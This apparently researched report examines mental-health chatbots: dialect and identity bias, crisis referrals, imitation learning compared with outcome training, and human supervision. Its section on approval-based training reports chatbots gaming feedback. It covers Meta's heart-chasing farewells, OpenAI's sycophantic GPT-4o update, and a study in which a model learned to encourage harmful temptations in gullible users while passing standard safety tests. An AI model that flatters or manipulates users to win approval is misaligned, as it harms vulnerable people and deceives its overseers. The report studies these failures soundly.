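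Training on local calls made a large difference in both languages, taking the large AceGPT from none to 12 in Arabic and Llama from 11 to 16 in English. *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a method designed to work across languages matched models built only for Chinese. A developer may therefore not need a separate model for every language, but does need real examples from the people who will use the model.

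### African American English

Users can have similar problems within one language. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested software that detects emotion, a more detailed version of the tone classifier in Tessa. The test used 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Only African American speakers of the dialect judged the emotions in that half, while both speakers and non-speakers judged the rest.

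SpanEmo, a popular classifier, wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in the dialect. GPT-4o mini made this mistake less often, but still made it 2.8 times as often with the dialect as with general American English. It also missed joy four times as often in the dialect, and SpanEmo missed sadness about three times as often.

Judges who spoke the dialect generally saw more emotion in the tweets than other people did. More of the dialect tweets therefore counted as angry. This should have left fewer cases where the software wrongly detected anger, so the finding about those errors looks solid. But the judges' tendency to see more emotion may exaggerate how much joy and sadness the software missed. The tweets also date from 2010 to 2014, and only one or two people judged each dialect tweet.

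Swearing explains part of the pattern. The software's labels, like those of outsiders, correlated more strongly with swear words than the dialect speakers' labels did. A swear-word filter like the one on Tessa's platform would send speakers of this dialect reprimands more often, including when they are joking. If the tone classifier then missed their sadness, a hybrid chatbot would send them a reply written for someone in a better mood.

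### Crisis contacts in the wrong country

Testing from outside the United States, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues sent 2,046 messages to five models, including GPT-5 nano and Grok 4 Fast. The models commonly gave American crisis contacts. Wroclaw Medical University says wrong emergency numbers were the biggest problem in its team's test of 29 chatbots.

An app should not guess the user's country from their language. Someone who writes in Spanish from Texas needs a helpline number that works in the United States and a person who can answer in Spanish.

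Newer models seem to understand indirect distress in Mexican Spanish fairly well. In June 2026, Chacón Sartori tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with simulated users, including older, indigenous and deported people. One user insists she is just a little tired, but mentions that she has stopped eating, given away her cat and cancelled her therapy. Another model scored the conversations out of ten. To get full marks on crisis contacts, a chatbot had to offer a suitable Mexican service, such as Línea de la Vida, rather than mention hotlines in general.

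In a crisis scenario that Chacón Sartori ran five times, GPT-5.5 averaged 9.4 for recognising the danger. Claude Opus 4.7 had the steadiest scores overall, but its score for crisis contacts ranged from 2 to 10 across five runs of one scenario, so the same user could get a nearly complete referral one evening and almost none the next. Rein and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and action in English, so Spanish may not be the cause. The English half of Chacón Sartori's test could have settled the question, but it was not run.

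The scores are also somewhat generous, since the average over all conversations fell from 8.5 to 7.1 when the same judge had to mark specific yes-or-no items. However, the test used the models without a company's own instructions, and a product made for Mexico could include the local phone numbers. Larger tests still tend to leave out languages other than English. DistressBench, which appeared in October 2026, is entirely in English, and Rein and colleagues acknowledge that its criteria centre on the United States.

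### Replies that change with the user's identity

A chatbot may understand every word and still treat people differently. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) describes two opposite faults found in earlier research: very generic sympathy for some groups and stereotypes about others.

*Can AI Relate* (2024) found the clearest difference by race. GPT-4's replies to real posts from people seeking help showed 2% to 15% less empathy when the poster was Black, and 5% to 17% less when the poster was Asian, than when the poster was white or of unknown race. The model could infer race from what people wrote. When the researchers edited posts to mention a particular group and kept the rest the same, empathy varied only slightly, so much of the gap in the real posts may have come from their subjects or wording. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current models.

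Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, tested ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026 on 50 real questions from a counselling website. They used three versions of each question: the original, one that began by saying the writer was straight, and one that gave an identity such as lesbian, bisexual or transgender. They ran every version three times, which produced 450 replies.

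| Found in at least one of three replies | Original | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the user's identity | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 39 of 50 |
| Focused on identity unnecessarily | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Treated the user in a discriminatory way | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Refused to answer | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions, which differed mostly in their explanations. Two gay men asked about problems they had not connected with their sexuality. When one asked why he could no longer laugh, ChatGPT suggested that many gay men use humour as a social shield. When the other asked about depression caused by chronic pain, it told him not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

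Discrimination affects people's mental health, so it is reasonable for a chatbot to pay some attention to identity. A good therapist would keep discrimination in mind too, but would ask whether it was relevant before suggesting it as a cause. The counting rule also makes the problem look more frequent than it is, because one reply in three was enough to count.

The oddest mistake was in the reply to an original version, in which a woman asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication could be causing them. ChatGPT answered as if she had said she was bisexual and was worried about it, leaving her question about a possible symptom of psychosis unanswered. The researchers opened a new chat for each question but used the app's default settings, so a detail saved from an earlier chat might explain the reply.

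### Karim and the Jordan trial

X2AI, the company behind Tessa, had tried years earlier to reach people in another language. Silicon Republic's *AI now providing psychological support for Syrian refugees* (2016) reported its plan for Karim, a chatbot that would text with refugees in Arabic. Karim analysed the emotional state behind a message and replied with comments, questions and recommendations. Electronic Specifier, a technology news site, wrote that refugee camps had little or no mental health care, so people there needed support, but Karim would often have had nobody to hand a user over to.

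Michiel Rauws and his co-founder travelled to three sites in and around Beirut and tried Karim with about 60 Syrians, according to Nature World News (2016). One tester, a 33-year-old named Ahmed, said it felt like talking to a real person, though people said similar things about ELIZA. The trial shows that some refugees were willing to use Karim, but X2AI does not appear to have published data on whether users felt better, how often Karim misunderstood them or what it did when someone was in danger. The company has since closed, so it is unlikely that such data will be published.

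The World Health Organization took a slower approach with STARS, a scripted chatbot course for distressed young people. *System-Level Tensions in Scaling Digital Mental Health* reports that its developers consulted young people and mental health experts in several low- and middle-income countries, then adapted the course for Jordan, where the chatbot is called Salam. According to *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention*, users choose their answers from a list and everyone gets essentially the same content. Salam therefore doesn't need to interpret dialect, but its buttons, like those of other chatbots, can hide a problem.

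In *Evaluation of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*, 60 distressed people aged 18 to 21 received either ten lessons from the chatbot Salam or a web page of basic information. Those in the chatbot group could also have five weekly phone calls with a trained helper, whom they could tell about problems that the chatbot's button options didn't cover.

The trial tested whether the course and the research methods were workable, but was too small to show a modest benefit. *Scalable Technology for Adolescents and Youth to Reduce Stress* sets out a full trial to measure the effect on depression and anxiety. That trial includes Syrian refugees, the people Karim was meant to help. If the course works, the phone calls will make it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

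### A referral chatbot in England

Some people who are poorly served by health services may prefer to use a chatbot when referring themselves for treatment. NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England, lets people refer themselves without seeing a doctor first. Several of its services added a chatbot called Limbic Access to their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how the chatbot collects contact details, checks eligibility and asks standard questions about symptoms, then attaches the answers to the patient's referral record.

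*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) covered 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services using a chatbot and by 6% at those using ordinary web forms. The increases were larger for some minorities, at 29% for ethnic minorities and 179% for non-binary people, according to The Loh Down on Science's radio feature *Bot Therapy*.

A large percentage increase can represent few people. If a service had ten non-binary patients before (an invented figure), a 179% rise would add about 18. The services were also not assigned at random, so those that bought the chatbot may have been making other efforts to reach these groups. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, who ran the study, worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot. Still, the comparison with similar services makes it unlikely that a general rise in demand explains the whole result.

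A plausible reason is that some people prefer to seek care without going through another person. The Mental Elf, a website that discusses mental health research, lists stigma, the expectation of stigma and a lack of trust in professionals among the main barriers to care. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, bisexual and gender-minority participants preferred referring themselves because it was anonymous and they avoided being judged.

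A referral chatbot also has much less to get right than a therapy chatbot. It asks for facts the service needs and doesn't have to interpret the user's family, faith or sexuality. If it misunderstands an answer, a clinician can ask again at the assessment. When a therapy chatbot misreads an idiom, the user gets a wrong reply right away, and there may be nobody to correct it. A referral chatbot can still fail people who read little English or are in immediate danger, so it needs translations and a crisis module.

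More referrals do not guarantee more treatment. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* examined the same national programme, under its earlier name, in four south London boroughs. People from ethnic minorities were less likely than white British people to refer themselves. Most minority groups were also less likely to be assessed once referred and to start treatment once assessed. As an invented example, if 60% of those referred are assessed and 60% of those assessed start treatment, 29 extra referrals lead to about ten extra patients in treatment, and the chatbot can do little about the other 19.

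## Copying practitioners compared with training for results

In many of the failures described so far, a chatbot copies what practitioners do with one group of people, and then a different group uses it. Researchers who teach cars and robots by example have studied this problem mathematically, and much of their work applies to chatbots.

### The error of a copy

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets two aims side by side. Imitation looks for a rule for choosing replies, π, that is as close as possible to the practitioner's own rule, π₀. Outcome training looks for the rule that brings patients the most benefit, U, on average:

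**imitation: minimise the distance between π and π₀**

**outcome training: maximise the average U when π chooses the replies**

Training a program to copy practitioners does not take into account whether patients benefit. Weisenthal imagines doctors who prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, based only on cholesterol levels. A program that copied these doctors perfectly would prescribe the same way whether or not its patients had fewer heart attacks.

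Even a copy of excellent practitioners depends on which conversations it learned from. Let *p*(x) be the share of training conversations that are of kind x, *q*(x) the share in actual use, and *e*(x) the chance that the copy's reply to x is one a good practitioner would not send. Then:

**error in use = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) ÷ p(x)] × e(x)**

The error in use is therefore the training error, with each kind of conversation reweighted by how much more or less common it is in use than in training. The numbers in this example are invented.

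| Kind of conversation | Share in training (p) | Share in use (q) | Weight (q ÷ p) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday worries | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 1% |
| Signs of an illness | 10% | 50% | 5 | 10% |
| Kinds absent from training | 0% | 20% | undefined | unknown |

The copy makes errors 1.9% of the time on the training conversations. In use, the cases in the first two rows alone produce an error rate of 5.3%. Those in the last row could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, and the training data cannot be used to narrow that range.

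If developers know the weights, they can make under-represented examples count for more during training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) calls this the standard solution when the training data cover every case that occurs in use. When they don't, its proposed method requires some examples from the new setting. Large weights also make the results less reliable. If 10 of 10,000 training conversations are of a kind that makes up 20% of use, each counts 200 times, and the replies to a fifth of users depend on those ten conversations.

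Language models still have this problem. The internet contains messages from people with every illness, but a model that learns by imitation also needs good replies to those messages. The first version of Therabot, which learned from peer-support forums, imitated the despair in them as well as the comfort.

### How one odd reply leads to another

A chatbot's own replies also affect what users say next. If a user says an exam went badly and the chatbot offers condolences for a death, the user might write, "What? Nobody died." Few therapists have had to answer that, so a chatbot that copies therapists has few examples to guide its next reply, which may well be odd too.

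Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such compounding errors can grow with the square of a task's length. If a copy errs at a rate ε on the expert's own conversations, and a bad turn costs at most 1, then over *T* turns:

**extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε**

For 50 turns and a 1% error rate, the limit is 50² × 0.01 = 25 bad turns on average, or half the conversation. A copy could average a 1% error rate by giving a bad opening reply half the time and making no errors of its own after that. If a bad opening ruins everything that follows, half of all conversations lose all 50 turns, which averages 25 bad turns per conversation.

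Most cases would be milder. The table compares the worst case with three others in which the 1% risk is the same at every turn. The third row uses a formula from earlier work, quoted in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010).

| Expected bad turns at a 1% error rate | 10 turns | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
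| Mistakes have no later effect | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A mistake ruins every later turn | 0.5 | 10.9 | 37.2 |
| A mistake lasts until another happens to reverse it | 0.5 | 9.4 | 28.7 |
| Worst case (T²ε) | 1 | 25 | 100 |

Ross and his colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to have the expert correct the learner's own attempts. The learner first trains on the expert's examples and then acts on its own. The expert reviews the situations the learner got into and marks what an expert would have done in each, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. After several rounds, the learner has seen how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and his colleagues tested this on two video games, a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

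With this training the limit falls to *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is now the error rate on the learner's own conversations and *u* is the most bad turns that one mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If *u* is 1, the limit for 50 turns is 0.5 bad turns instead of 25. But if a bad reply makes a frightened user close the app for good, no expert can take over, *u* may be as large as the number of turns in the whole conversation, and the advantage disappears.

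Tessa's makers did something similar by hand, reading the program's conversations each month and rewriting its lines. The method helps with unfamiliar users only if the experts correct conversations with such users. A chatbot corrected only on its conversations with trial volunteers would learn to recover from the mistakes it makes with them, but might not learn to recover from those it makes with other people.

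### When the quadratic penalty disappears

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this quadratic growth is avoidable. It studies copies trained with logarithmic loss, the usual method for training language models, which penalises a learner more heavily the lower the probability it gave the expert's actual choice. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task if the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and copies an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If the total penalty for mistakes also has a fixed limit however long the task is, the number need not grow at all.

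Therapists don't meet the last of these conditions, since two good therapists may answer the same message differently, and so may one therapist on different days. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary and penalties add up turn by turn, error can again grow with the square of the conversation's length, although this is avoidable if mistakes are easy to recover from. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) had already proved that without extra assumptions no algorithm can avoid this growth, even one that can ask the expert what to do.

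A learner that cannot represent the expert's rule can fall short of the best copy it could have become, by a margin that grows with the length of the sequence. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* for any training method that adds up errors step by step, as next-word prediction does. One reason they give for a learner being unable to represent the rule is that the expert has information the learner lacks.

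Tests of language models suggest that mistakes do persist in practice. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of writing and problem-solving task, giving them the details either all at once or over several messages. Models performed 39% worse on average when the details came gradually, and those that made a mistake did not recover.

Copying errors may not be why models do worse in long conversations. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. Training can at least partly fix the weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to behave in long exchanges as they do when they have all the details at once, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message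 performance. This method depends on the model already giving a good answer once it has all the facts, and in therapy some of the facts are never written down.

### Hidden information

Session transcripts record a therapist's reply but leave out much of what prompted it, such as the client's expression or a colleague's remark in the corridor. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the general problem of an expert having information that the learner lacks, because of poor record-keeping or the expert's own knowledge.

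*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver whose decision depends on what is in front, behind and to the side. A learner with all three views can copy the driver perfectly and score 1. Without the side camera, it scores 0.5 whatever rule it follows, and more footage from the other two cameras would not help. Imitation can sometimes still work when the learner is missing information the expert has, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test for when it can. The test requires a map of what influences the expert's choices, and nobody has a complete one for a therapist.

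In a hypothetical clinical example, 100 clients tell a therapist over video, "I'm fine, just tired." Ten of them look dreadful, so the therapist asks those ten about suicide and gives the other 90 advice about sleep. A chatbot trained to copy the therapist from the text alone learns from 100 identical messages with two different replies. If it always gives the more common reply, it matches the therapist 90% of the time but misses all ten people in danger. If it gives the two replies in the same proportions as the therapist, it asks ten people at random about suicide, and on average only one of them is in danger.

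If the same chatbot serves a group in which 50 of every 100 people who write that sentence are in danger, the version that always recommends sleep agrees with the therapist half the time, though the users' words haven't changed. Reweighting the training conversations by *q* ÷ *p* cannot fix this, because the message is the same in both groups and only the right answer differs.

A chatbot could ask for the information it lacks, but an expert who already has that information has no need to ask, so the examples may not contain the question. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes a known weakness of copying an expert with privileged information, which is that the copy does not learn actions whose only purpose is to find something out. In the paper's own experiments, which used simulated walking robots, copying a fully informed expert became less competitive with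 learning by trial and error as the researchers added random movement.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the learner first infer what the expert knew. It proves that this can work from examples alone, but only under strong assumptions. In practice, the method also uses data from exploration, which for a chatbot would mean trying out replies to see what happens.

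### What results can teach

A chatbot trained on how its users fare can learn what helps them without being given a therapist's reasons. If users who sound tired do better when the chatbot asks about suicide, it can learn to ask, even if no practitioner in its training examples did. It could also learn to avoid a common professional habit that harms users, while a chatbot trained only to copy practitioners would repeat it.

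Training for results is most promising as a way to learn what works for whom, since the treatment that is best on average may be wrong for a particular group. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression*, a trial with 951 adults, found that choosing care to fit each patient from the start improved depression more than the usual approach, which starts most people on low-intensity treatment and adds more if it fails. Fitting care to the patient also cost slightly more.

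Some systems already adapt to results. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* sets out a trial for 320 American veterans with chronic back pain. The program uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that earn a high score become more likely. The score is each patient's daily step count, which the program uses to adjust the kind and amount of CBT support. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of a similar approach to exercise coaching.

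Step counts are an unusually convenient result because a device records them every day. A depression score might come every two weeks, after hundreds of replies, with no sign of which reply affected it. The worst outcomes are also rare. If one user in 1,000 has a serious crisis in a given month and a style of reply doubles that risk (both figures are invented), a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

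Nobody could ethically run that trial on purpose. Weisenthal regards the ethics of experimenting on patients as one of the main obstacles to training a medical chatbot on outcomes. The alternative is to train on existing records, but these can be misleading. Users who received a crisis number will have fared worse than others because they were already in more danger. A system trained without accounting for that difference could learn to stop giving out the number.

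Training on results can also make a system less careful with rare cases. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a small medical language model on simulated patients. The model had to decide what to ask, when to stop asking and what to do about repeat prescriptions, urgent symptoms and drug doses. Each question carried a small penalty, and the final decision earned a score. Training on the score alone often raised the average score, but the model learned to ask too few questions. In one dangerous case of abdominal pain, the model should ideally have gathered four findings before starting emergency treatment, but it decided after one.

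Giving the model credit for questions that reduced uncertainty helped in the task about urgent symptoms. But when a model had first learned from careful examples, outcome training raised its average score by cutting questions and made it worse at high-risk cases. Outcome training also did not reliably fill the gap when the examples had left out a rare dangerous case, partly because trial and error cannot reward a good reply that the model hardly ever tries. The evidence on high-risk cases is limited because the test set for urgent symptoms contained only two. Still, outcome training may not fix the blind spots that a mental-health chatbot acquires by copying practitioners.

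### When approval replaces recovery

User approval is much easier to collect than evidence of recovery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta measured approval by the hearts that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Meta trained a model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot partly on those predictions. In live tests, the version that gave hearts the most weight in training received 28% more of them.

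The same version scored lower on helpfulness and safety than one trained without hearts. Users seldom send a heart after a refusal, so the model that predicted hearts gave low scores even to appropriate refusals. People also tend to send hearts at the end of a conversation, and when the training went too far, the chatbot began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who sent more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Continued use is a reasonable test of a product, but a depressed person may keep coming back because nothing has improved.

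OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o whose training used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company believes that its changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited this behaviour. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in the trial liked it, so OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

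Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on approval can produce harm that is much harder to notice than flattery directed at everyone. They trained a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by a language model. In the therapy setting, these users described a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence.

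At first every simulated user approved of replies that encouraged the temptation, and within a few rounds the chatbot was giving such replies. The researchers then made only 2% of the users approve of them. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent people who approved of sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and continued to treat the others properly. Other differences in the background notes were enough to produce the same effect, without labelling anyone gullible.

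Of every 100 users, 98 approve of sound advice and two approve of encouragement. A chatbot can win approval from all 100 only by telling the two groups apart, so training for approval pushes the model to do this whenever users' messages make it possible. The company would see approval rise from 98% to 100%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

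Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but sometimes led to subtler harmful behaviour. For example, in a separate test about booking tickets, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

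Williams and colleagues used no real users, they designed the feedback to be exploitable, and each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply. The experiment shows that this kind of training can lead a chatbot to single people out, but not how often that happens in real products.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false or hand over a personal decision. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Some users later regretted sending personal messages the chatbot had written, so people can approve of a response in the moment and think differently afterwards.

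Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that predicts which replies people prefer, like those developers use in training. It had been trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, but did not reliably score the worrying ones lower. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbot advisers had a hidden aim. People they advised had five to eight times the odds of choosing the worse option, but still rated the advisers as helpful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. None of this work found a commercial chatbot learning to single out vulnerable people, but it shows that ratings are a poor way to detect such a chatbot.

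The warm reply in the earlier example helps most people but harms those with a hidden condition. That harm would eventually count against the reply if success were measured by symptoms, but thumbs-up ratings would count it as a success when a person with OCD has just been reassured.

### Whether imitation is to blame

Tessa gave its weight-loss advice after Cass added a generative feature that NEDA says it never approved. A defender of imitation could therefore argue that the fault was in the program's management and that copying practitioners had little to do with it. That is largely right as an account of who was responsible in May 2023.

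Copying practitioners was also part of the problem. In 2020, long before the upgrade, NEDA's chatbot praised a user who planned not to eat, because its writers had copied encouragement suited to healthy participants. The upgrade probably repeated the mistake with advice meant for the general public. Better management would have kept the new feature away from NEDA's visitors but would not have made the old script suitable for people who were already ill.

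Another defence of copying practitioners is that good ones refer people they can't help, so a better copy would too. This is partly persuasive, because a referral is something a practitioner says, which a model can learn from examples, and newer models handle crises better than older ones. But many referrals happen by telephone after the session, for reasons the transcript doesn't record. Therapy transcripts may also include few people in acute danger, because services send them elsewhere before therapy begins.

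### Mixed designs

Developers don't have to choose one method for everything. Weisenthal gives a formula that combines them:

**maximise: average U − λ × (distance from the practitioner's rule)**

When λ is zero, the system is trained only for results, and when λ is very large, it hardly departs from what practitioners do. In between, it departs from them only where the expected benefit outweighs the penalty. Meta used a related penalty to keep its chatbot close to the version it had started from, but the chatbot still produced the farewells when training gave hearts too much weight. The penalty limits how far a bad measure can move a system, but it doesn't correct the measure.

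*TherapyGym* (2026) trains a chatbot to meet professional standards instead of winning users' approval. The chatbot practises on simulated patients, and other language models score its safety and its skill in cognitive therapy. The researchers also built a set of expert ratings for checking those scores. Training on professional standards should discourage flattery, and the chatbot practises on conversations that its own replies have shaped, much as in Ross and colleagues' method. But the scores measure whether a session resembles good therapy, not whether a patient recovers, so the method is still closer to imitation than to training for results. The simulated patients also have to include the kinds of people who will later use the chatbot.

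In the back-pain program, the treatment is established CBT, and the learning system decides only how much and what kind of support each patient gets. A mental-health chatbot could work the same way, with clinicians writing the exercises and the system using patients' results to choose which one to offer next. The system might still offer an approved exercise to the wrong person, but it could not generate a farewell or a diet. Its developers could also keep the response to danger out of the training, so that training to raise average scores could not weaken it.

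If neither the practitioners' examples nor the measured results include anyone with anorexia, both parts of the formula are guesses about how to respond to people who have it, and even a well-chosen λ can't correct for that. A charity like NEDA would need conversations with people who are ill, and clinicians' replies to them, before it could sensibly train a chatbot by either method.

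## Human supervision, updates and closure

No chatbot design prevents every bad reply, so operators need to notice failures after release. NEDA learned how bad Tessa's dieting advice was when a visitor posted about it on Instagram. Operators can look for problems earlier by screening people at entry, reading transcripts and sending alerts to staff. They can also limit how much anyone uses the program, or have a human take part in every conversation.

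### Screening, transcript review and limits on use

Screening happens before the user receives any replies. It can direct people who are already ill to other help, and it costs little because a questionnaire needs no staff. But some people answer untruthfully, the questions miss others, and a single screening can't detect illness that begins later. Repeating the questions would help with the last problem, though it would probably drive some users away.

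Transcript review can find replies that nobody thought to test for, which is how Tessa's makers discovered the praise for "Don't eat". It finds them only after a user has seen them, and it means that strangers read private conversations. A small sample can also easily miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations and the operator reads *n* of them at random, then:

**chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

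If a failure occurs in one in 1,000 conversations, a reviewer who reads 200 has an 18% chance of seeing it. A 95% chance requires reading about 3,000, which would take roughly 75 hours at the very fast pace of Tessa's reviewers. Reading only the conversations a classifier has flagged is quicker, but reviewers will then find only the kinds of problems the classifier can detect.

Alongside, the chatbot for pupils in grades 4 to 12, closes the chat and gives crisis contacts if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours. This interrupts the long conversations in which chatbots' replies tend to get worse, but it may cut off a student who was about to say something important. A student with OCD who asks for reassurance three times every night would not reach this limit. Alongside also rewards students with coins and streaks, which Common Sense Media considers partly at odds with a design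 meant to send students back to people.

### Alerts to school staff

An alert helps only if several things go right in turn:

**share of users in danger who get help = share flagged × share of those alerts read in time × share of those followed by useful action**

If each of the three shares is 90% (an invented figure), about 73% of users in danger get help. Improving the classifier raises only the first share, the proportion of these users it detects. The second share may be the bigger problem in a school whose counsellor goes home at four o'clock, because there may be nobody to read alerts sent after that.

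In Common Sense Media's May 2026 assessment, testers simulated crises on Alongside accounts for children aged 8, 11 and 15. Each time, Alongside notified school staff, and a person followed up with the guardian and the school. In the most serious simulation, that person also began the mandatory reporting process.

The chatbot told the student that the counsellor would see the answers to its safety questions but not the earlier chat. Students may confide more readily when they know this, but the counsellor doesn't see earlier remarks that could make a vague answer alarming.

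The software also marked at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". The disclosure still appeared on the counsellor's dashboard, but a busy counsellor might reasonably leave an alert with that label until last. Alongside should never let its risk label lower the urgency of a suicidal disclosure before a person has read it.

Alerts for eating disorders were less consistent than those for suicidal thoughts. Alongside says that signs of purging or unsafe weight loss now trigger an immediate alert to the school, without its own staff reviewing the message first. Common Sense Media has not confirmed the change. Skipping the review should save time in an emergency, but it will probably also send schools more false alarms, and counsellors who receive many may become slower to open alerts.

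Alongside also failed to carry serious disclosures into later conversations. A student who had described a system of delusions could return and start again as a new user.

### A person in every conversation

At Sonar, a coach is responsible for every message, including those the software suggests. Coaches have a degree in psychology, social work or a similar field and complete 40 to 60 hours of training. They are not licensed clinicians, but licensed clinicians monitor the conversations live.

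When testers simulated symptoms of disordered eating and psychosis, Sonar's staff phoned the account's emergency contact and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. The coach kept talking to the tester and told them about the call as it happened. In the same assessment, Wysa's consumer app missed signs of both conditions. Sonar's result is impressive, although it comes from very few simulated crises. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), a press release, reports the same speed for Alongside, but the detailed findings give the 15-minute figure only for Sonar.

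Human supervision mainly requires staff time. A Sonar coach has about 15 active conversations in an average hour, and 30 or more at busy times. If all of them needed attention, the coach could give each one four minutes in an average hour and two or less at busy times. Sonar says only some do at any moment. It also reports that 77% of its users write late at night or early in the morning, so a service like this needs people on duty when schools are closed.

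Coaches may also come to approve suggested replies too readily. If 20 of every 1,000 suggestions are bad, a coach who catches 90% of them sends two bad replies, while one who trusts the software and catches half sends ten. Common Sense Media raises this as a risk but did not report seeing it in the tests. It recommends training coaches to spot common AI errors, rewarding them for corrections and reviewing records of what they approve. Sonar could also measure the problem by deliberately inserting flawed suggestions and blocking any that a coach approves.

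There is little evidence that either service improves students' mental health. No peer-reviewed study of Sonar exists. The company says that referrals to clinicians fell by 33% at partner schools, which could mean that students needed less help or that coaches failed to refer students who should have seen a clinician.

A published study of Alongside found that students' distress was slightly lower after one month but not significantly lower after three. Students who began with high distress improved at both points. But the study compared students only with their own earlier scores, so some might have improved without Alongside.

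### Checking an update before release

An update can make earlier checks out of date. Woebot Health was cautious with its generative version and ran a randomised trial, but Campellone and colleagues gave that version to only about 80 people. A group that size is large enough to find common faults but far too small to rule out rare ones. Even if none of 80 users came to harm, the true rate of harm could be almost 4%.

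Operators can also keep a file of difficult messages, including every message that has ever produced a bad reply, and send them all to a new version before release. This costs much less than a trial. A file for Tessa would have needed questions about losing weight from people who mention an eating disorder. A generative chatbot may answer the same message well once and badly the next time, so the operator has to send each one many times. After that, the operator can release the update to a small share of users, read their conversations and switch back to the old version if something goes wrong.

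Removing supervision changes the service, as a software update does. Clinicians oversaw the conversations in the Therabot trial, so a company that released the chatbot without that oversight would be offering something the trial did not test.

### Why nobody knows how often chatbots cause harm

Researchers have described many possible harms but measured few of them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) examined 119 papers. The theoretical papers alone named 22 kinds of risk and harm, from false information to emotional dependence. The reviewers could not establish how common or how severe most of these are.

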